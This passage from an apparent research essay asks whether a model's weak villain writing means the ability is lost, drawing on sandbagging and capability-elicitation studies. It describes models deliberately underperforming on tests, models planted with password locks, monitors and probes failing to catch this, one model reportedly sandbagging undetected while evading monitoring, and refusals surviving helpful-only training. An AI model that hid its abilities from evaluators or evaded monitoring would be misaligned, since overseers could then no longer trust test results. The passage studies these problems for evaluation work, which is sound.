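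In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, insecure code did not produce similar misalignment when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. They suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind an answer. If this holds for fiction, each training scene should follow a writer's request for a villain. The tester should still check the model's ordinary answers afterwards, because nobody has shown that this safeguard carries over from code to stories.

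### A test with new villains and a control

As with exemplars, a fair test uses different villains from the training scenes, so that copying can't explain an improvement. The training scenes might all feature courtiers who flatter their rivals, while the test scenes feature a swindler whose victim thinks the plan was her own, or a parent who controls a grown son through guilt.

The model could still have learned something general about manipulation from the flatterers, so the tester needs a control that never had the ability to show how much a model can learn from these scenes. A good control would be a model with the same design whose pretraining text contained no manipulative characters, although filtering them all out would be difficult. An untrained network with random weights would be simpler, but it couldn't write English after 20 scenes. The base model should also receive the same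 scenes in the same order, with the same training settings, because EDL depends on the training method.

Readers who don't know which model wrote which scene would then judge the scenes against a standard set in advance. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of acceptable scenes about new kinds of villain.

| | Before training | After 20 scenes | After 5,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
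| Base model | 10% | 35% | 45% |
| Control that never had the ability | 0% | 1% | 30% |
| Finished model, if the ability is latent | 1% | 33% | 45% |
| Finished model, if the ability is lost | 1% | 2% | 32% |

The results after 20 scenes are the most useful. If the finished model improves almost as fast as the base model while the control barely changes, the scenes can't have taught the finished model much, and it must have kept most of what it needed. If the finished model learns as slowly as the control, even though the base model could already write such villains, that would be the best evidence of lost range that any test described so far could provide. Training a second copy of the finished model on equally good scenes about decent people would show whether any good fiction has the same effect.

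Failed fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than more failed prompts would be, because training can remove obstacles that block every prompt, such as a tendency to refuse. But the failure may still come from the method. The training scenes may be poor or too unlike the model's own writing, or the judge may reject subtle villains. Some methods train only a small set of added weights, and *Bits That Count* found limits on how much information these can absorb. Training them may be enough to elicit an ability the model already has but not to teach it a new one.

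To check whether the training was adequate, the tester could take a model that writes good villains, lock this ability behind a password, and train it on the same scenes. If the locked model doesn't recover the ability either, the finished model's failure shows only that the training was inadequate. If the locked model and the base model both improve but the finished model doesn't, even after 5,000 scenes, the finished model probably lacks something that the other two have. Even this result wouldn't prove that the ability is gone, because natural obstacles can be harder to remove than a password lock, and the model might still learn to write Maeve from better scenes or longer training.

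## What sandbagging research and dangerous-capability tests add

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities face the same problem as the writer with twenty shouting matches. When a model fails to break into a test network, they have to decide whether it can't do this or whether the test didn't bring the ability out. A wrong answer could be much more serious here, so they have thought harder about when a failure is evidence of inability.

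*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how dangerous-capability tests usually work. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks that need similar skills, and try to get the model to do them. If they can't, they treat the model as safe to release. This assumes that they thought of every relevant danger, that a model which fails the stand-in would also fail the real task, and that their elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart argue that if a developer can't justify these assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests.

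How much elicitation is adequate depends on the danger. If the worry is misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than a malicious user could. They can give themselves an advantage, for example by fine-tuning a version without safety training. If the worry is a model acting on its own, they have to get close to the limit of its ability, and Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could justify claiming to have done that. The same distinction applies to claims about fiction. A few skilled prompters could find out whether a working novelist is likely to get a good Maeve from a model, but the claim that the ability is absent from the weights is about the model's limit.

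Evaluators also worry about sandbagging, because a dangerous model that failed on purpose would look safe. Researchers test whether their methods would expose sandbagging by trying to recover abilities they planted themselves.

### Recovering planted abilities without training

*The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, tested elicitation techniques on two kinds of model with hidden abilities: ordinary password-locked models and a new type designed to resist elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both, while steering failed. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the resistant models. The results also suggested that combining techniques helps.

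Prompting can therefore recover a hidden ability in one format and fail to recover one in another. Writing a villain scene is more like writing a program than answering a multiple-choice question, so when prompts fail to produce such a scene, that is weaker evidence of inability than the multiple-choice results might suggest. Failing to improve Maeve by steering is even weaker evidence.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* made the task harder by including honest models. A red team prepared ten models, five for a trial round and five harder ones for the final. In each round, two were sandbagging and three were honest. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made the models. In the final, it had 160 person-hours in which it couldn't train the models, then 80 in which it could. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

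| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one of the five models right before training and two after. It probably exaggerated its percentages, because the rules rewarded confident verdicts. Even so, after 160 hours it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to release.

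Most of these early mistakes came from prompting. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including apparently irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. Many of the prompts, even some irrelevant ones, improved honest models at least as much as sandbagging models. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the team couldn't tell from a trusted model how large a normal improvement should be. If an unusual prompt improves Maeve, the model can do better than it did before, but this doesn't show that refusal training or anything else was holding it back.

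Yew was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing. It was not sandbagging, but the blue team found its mistakes suspicious because they expected more from a model of that apparent size. Similarly, a tester could assume that any large, fluent model can write a subtle villain, and then blame refusal training when the model fails, even if it never had the skill.

The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. These correctly flagged Cedar across many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's habit of using double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), such probes behave differently from model to model and work poorly on new types of deception. They would probably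 be even less useful for fiction. The blue team trained its probes on statements made by models pretending to be honest or dishonest characters, so such a probe might react to Maeve's lies whether or not the model was holding back.

After the game, the researchers added random noise to the models' weights, hoping to disrupt whatever caused the underperformance. A model's best score under noise was on average 9.4% above its normal score on tasks where it was sandbagging, and 3.8% above on tasks where it was performing well. The effect was too inconsistent to identify sandbagging reliably.

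### What training recovered

Once the blue team could train the models, it fine-tuned them on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. This recovered all of Cedar's hidden performance. Later analysis showed that the same method would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by 35 percentage points, but the team had run out of time to try it.

Oak's score rose by 35 points, but the password that unlocked its hidden ability raised it by only 13, so the other 22 must have come from something else. The demonstration may have taught Oak a better approach to the task, or brought out an ability that the password didn't unlock. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the best test score, which tends to exaggerate gains. If a model writes much better villains after fine-tuning, the improvement could similarly combine a recovered ability with a new one.

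Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and a trusted reference model gained the same amount on a reasoning test. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the moves in the demonstration. A model that reuses the plot of a training scene in its next story would be doing much the same thing.

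Training on a different task raised the hacking score only for Cedar, the model that sandbagged broadly. Its score rose by 17 points after one science demonstration. Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking, improved on a reasoning test after a demonstration from that test, but its hacking score didn't change. If a model has trouble only with manipulators, training it on scenes about tyrants and murderers might likewise not improve how it writes Maeve, and that failure would be little evidence of whether it could write her.

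The researchers also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model performed better, and performance declined considerably on most tasks. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way, though often with training examples much closer to the tests. These models underperformed because of a planted rule, not reluctance, so removing refusals might still help a model that is reluctant to write dark fiction. But the result shows that a model can stop refusing and still perform below its ability.

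The rules of the game barred the red team from including an honest model whose scores had fallen by more than five points from those of the model it was made from. The researchers explain that they needed this rule because they could not reliably verify that a model had lost an ability. A model that scored worse might still have the ability and show it only under certain conditions. This problem bears directly on claims of lost range. The researchers had full access to the weights, as well as tasks with known answers, which is more than most people have when they test how well a model writes villains.

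The experiment used only ten models and one blue team, so it can't give reliable success rates for any technique. Both sandbagging models in the final were based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and nearly everything the teams tested had a clear right answer. The researchers warn that sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended work, and that for tasks such as research it may be impossible to write an ideal demonstration to train on. Reinforcement learning could replace demonstrations, but only if someone can judge the results reliably. For fiction, published novels provide plenty of good demonstrations, so judging is likely to be the harder part.

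### When may an evaluator stop looking?

Planted abilities show which techniques tend to work, but an evaluator also has to decide when a failure is good enough evidence to act on. The essay from Redwood Research sets out an argument for this. It treats a capability evaluation as an attempt to find an upper bound, a score that the model won't exceed once people are using it. To defend a bound based on prompting, a developer would:

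1. list the ways the model might underperform on the test;
2. show that training removes most of them;
3. argue that the remaining ones are unlikely.

The developer starts with a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. According to the essay, such a model might still underperform because of sandbagging, harm aversion or imitation of humans, among other reasons. Harm aversion, a reluctance to do dangerous tasks, may develop even without refusal training. Imitation is a problem when the model does what a typical person would do instead of the best it can.

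The second step depends on whether the problem also shows up during training. Harm aversion probably does, so if the developer includes some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training, a reluctant model will do badly on them and training will correct it. A sandbagging model might fail only on the few tests that matter most. Suppose a developer trains on five dangerous tasks and tests on five others. If the model underperforms only on colluding with other AIs, and that is one of the test tasks, training will never correct the problem. Redwood Research therefore expects training to remove harm aversion more easily than targeted sandbagging.

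Reluctance to write manipulators should be closer to harm aversion. There is no reason for this reluctance to appear only in tests, so it should also soften the villains in ordinary users' stories. A developer could therefore try to remove it by training a version of the model to carry out all kinds of requests, including many for dark fiction, and then testing the villains it writes again.

This works only if the training penalizes the actual fault. Redwood Research separately requires that underperformance lead to a lower reward or a higher loss. If the grader accepts any fluent scene with a villain in it, a shouting match gets the full reward, and training doesn't push the model to write anything better. Training mostly on chemistry questions and code might also leave a reluctance that appears only in fiction. Training a model to comply wouldn't help if it is imitating the villains a typical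 amateur would write, because the problem then isn't reluctance.

There is also some evidence that harm aversion can survive helpful-only training. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic didn't think this changed its conclusions, but the result means that testing even a helpful-only version can't completely rule out refusal pressure.

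For the third step, Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it can't work out how to, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, and it does worse on harder problems in the usual way. Redwood judged in its essay that models of the time could barely reason about such a strategy. That is no longer safe to assume, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform on tests undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

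The other two kinds of evidence reflect a dilemma for a sandbagging model. If it fails on only a few tasks, its scores look odd, and if it fails on many, engineers who are trying to improve it will probably train the problem away. Poor villain writing could avoid both outcomes without any strategy on the model's part. Villain scores on Moral RolePlay are only slightly low, and a developer that measures coding far more closely than fiction may never notice the weakness. If the problem persisted through several generations of models, that would therefore be poor evidence that it is hard to fix.

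If prompting isn't enough, the developer can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Redwood Research warns that this can fail for ordinary reasons, such as too few demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can also fail if a sandbagging model deliberately avoids the approach that would earn a high reward. A model that always writes shouting matches would also miss that approach, but not deliberately. Redwood Research recommends that people suggest an approach and check that the model follows it. A tester could suggest that Maeve flatter Erawan into revealing his plans, then reward the scenes in which she does so convincingly.

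### How developers argue for inability in 2026

Anthropic's September system card shows how a developer now defends a claim of inability. One threshold in the card, CB-2, is met if a model could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor awareness of its own errors, and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

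For part of the evidence, experts used a helpful-only version of the model to plan attacks, then rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given any model a 4. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Such wide disagreement about one model suggests that the result depends partly on who uses or judges it, and fiction testers should expect the same.

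One reported weakness closely resembles the trouble with Maeve. The model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design, however the testers prompted it. This could be a real limit on its ability or a habit learned in post-training. Anthropic adds that some of the model's weaknesses may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version, so a tester who uses such a version to rule out refusal pressure may be testing a model that writes slightly worse.

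Three months earlier, Anthropic had described the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5 as "much less clear and obvious" than for previous models. In one exercise, biologists without specialist knowledge of plant disease used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of their three teams did better than all three specialist teams. Anthropic also found that users with more expertise got more out of the model, and expected that better prompting and supporting software could probably fix some of its faults, such as invented citations and forgotten constraints. So by Anthropic's own account, some of the weaknesses seen in testing were partly due to elicitation.

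Testing a helpful-only version also helps to separate unwillingness from inability. In July, Anthropic reported that the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused to run harmful influence campaigns, but refusing doesn't show whether it could run one. The company instead based its claim of inability on the helpful-only version, which remained well below the skill needed to run a campaign on its own. By September, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range of concern on an influence-campaign test. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for the model and used simulated people as targets.

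To check for sandbagging, Anthropic took 500 random transcripts from the helpful-only version's biology tests and 300 from Mythos 5.1's hacking tests. An AI grader rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. From the 500 biology transcripts, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of all transcripts from those tests would be rated higher. But this limit covers only sandbagging the grader could notice. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. The researchers thought current models probably couldn't sandbag so undetectably without special training, but they offered no firm assurance.

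### Unexplained thresholds and poor elicitation

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, complained that developers publish test results without explaining why the results indicate safety or what would change their minds. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI concluded, without explaining how, that the model was below its threshold for high risk.

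Some of the elicitation was also poor. When other researchers repeated a set of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the model's success rate rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta was right that the model wasn't dangerous, but the failures Meta relied on were no evidence for that conclusion. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Scores on a test of writing villains could change just as much if the test counted the best of ten scenes instead of the average.

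The 2026 system card is more informative than the reports Stein-Perlman criticized, at least in how it defines CB-2 and explains each expert rating. But a median rating of 2 doesn't settle whether a model could replace a rare expert. To decide that, Anthropic still has to estimate how much the model's remaining weaknesses matter. Similarly, a score of 2.5 on Moral RolePlay doesn't by itself show that a model can't write villains.

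Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, raises a related objection to an earlier Anthropic claim that its results were consistent with a model being unable to replace an engineer of a certain grade. The useful question is whether the results rule out the model being able to do so. The same objection applies to the argument that twenty shouting matches are consistent with lost range.

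Good practice can reduce these problems. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the checklist that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has for its own evaluators. They establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures, and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report techniques that didn't work. In tests of villain writing, a published list of failed prompts would let other people check whether the prompts used different techniques or were all versions of one. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have, so evaluators who stop early can greatly underestimate a model's ability.

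### How far the comparison with villains holds

Much of this applies to fiction. A single cause, such as refusal, can make every prompt fail, whether the test is about weapons or writing villains, which is why evaluators use helpful-only versions of a model. People testing fiction outside the company that made the model usually can't get such a version. They can get open models edited to refuse less, but these may write worse for reasons unrelated to refusal. Both kinds of test also need fine-tuning and planted controls.

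Redwood Research points out that planted controls can only show that a method recovers performance someone has already seen. Researchers could hide a model's ability to write fairly good manipulators and check that fine-tuning brings it back. But if the model could write a brilliant Maeve that no prompt has produced, they would have nothing to compare the recovered scenes with.

The comparison is weaker on motive. A sandbagging model has some reason or rule for doing worse on a test than elsewhere, but a model can write a weak villain simply because post-training made politeness or open conflict the easiest thing to write, without any plan or awareness of being tested. Making the request look less like a test is therefore unlikely to help much. Elicitation is easier in one respect, because a model with no strategy won't adapt to resist it. But there may be no setting in which the model writes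 a good villain, so a tester can't count on finding better writing in its responses to ordinary users.

Fiction also lacks a clear right answer. In one of the hacking tests in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the model either retrieved a hidden piece of text or didn't. The password also gave the researchers a score to compare with the one they recovered, so they could tell that Oak's 35-point gain was more than its hidden ability. Without a reliable score for Maeve before and after, a tester couldn't tell a full recovery from a partial one, or from new learning.

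### What each mistake costs

Dangerous-capability tests differ from tests of dark fiction most in the consequences of a mistake. If an evaluator wrongly decides that a model can't help build a weapon, the developer may release it with too few safeguards. Wrongly deciding that it can help leads to unnecessary restrictions, which hinder legitimate biologists but do much less harm.

These costs determine how sure someone should be before acting as if an ability is absent. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, *c* the cost of wrongly treating it as absent, and *d* the cost of wrongly treating it as present. Treating it as absent has the lower expected cost when:

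*p* < *d*/(*c* + *d*)

If missing a dangerous ability would be 99 times as bad as imposing unnecessary safeguards, the developer should treat the ability as absent only when *p* is below 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50%. In the earlier example of twenty failed techniques with a possible shared cause, there was still a 23% chance that the model had the ability. That would be far too high for a weapons test, but it could be low enough for a developer deciding whether to stop looking for prompts and start retraining a model on villains.

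Anthropic's decisions reflect this difference in consequences. It judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but still applied the expanded restrictions on biology research it had introduced for Mythos 5. It also treats its recent models as having the lesser ability, helping to produce known weapons, although it says it is hard to be fully confident that they have it.

In fiction, a false "can't" mainly wastes effort. Researchers might spend a year studying how post-training erases characters when the real cause is a refusal habit, or a developer might pay to teach a model something it could already do. Writers might give up on a model that needed only a better example. A false "can" also wastes effort, because people keep searching for a prompt that doesn't exist. Which mistake is worse depends on the project. If unnecessary retraining would cost ten times as much as an unnecessary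 search for prompts, the limit on *p* falls to 1/11, or about 9%, and a 23% chance that the ability remains is a good reason to keep searching.

Retraining could also make a model less safe, as the experiments with insecure code suggest. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model can no longer write villains and carelessly retrains it on thousands of cruel scenes, the retraining might also change how the model treats ordinary users.
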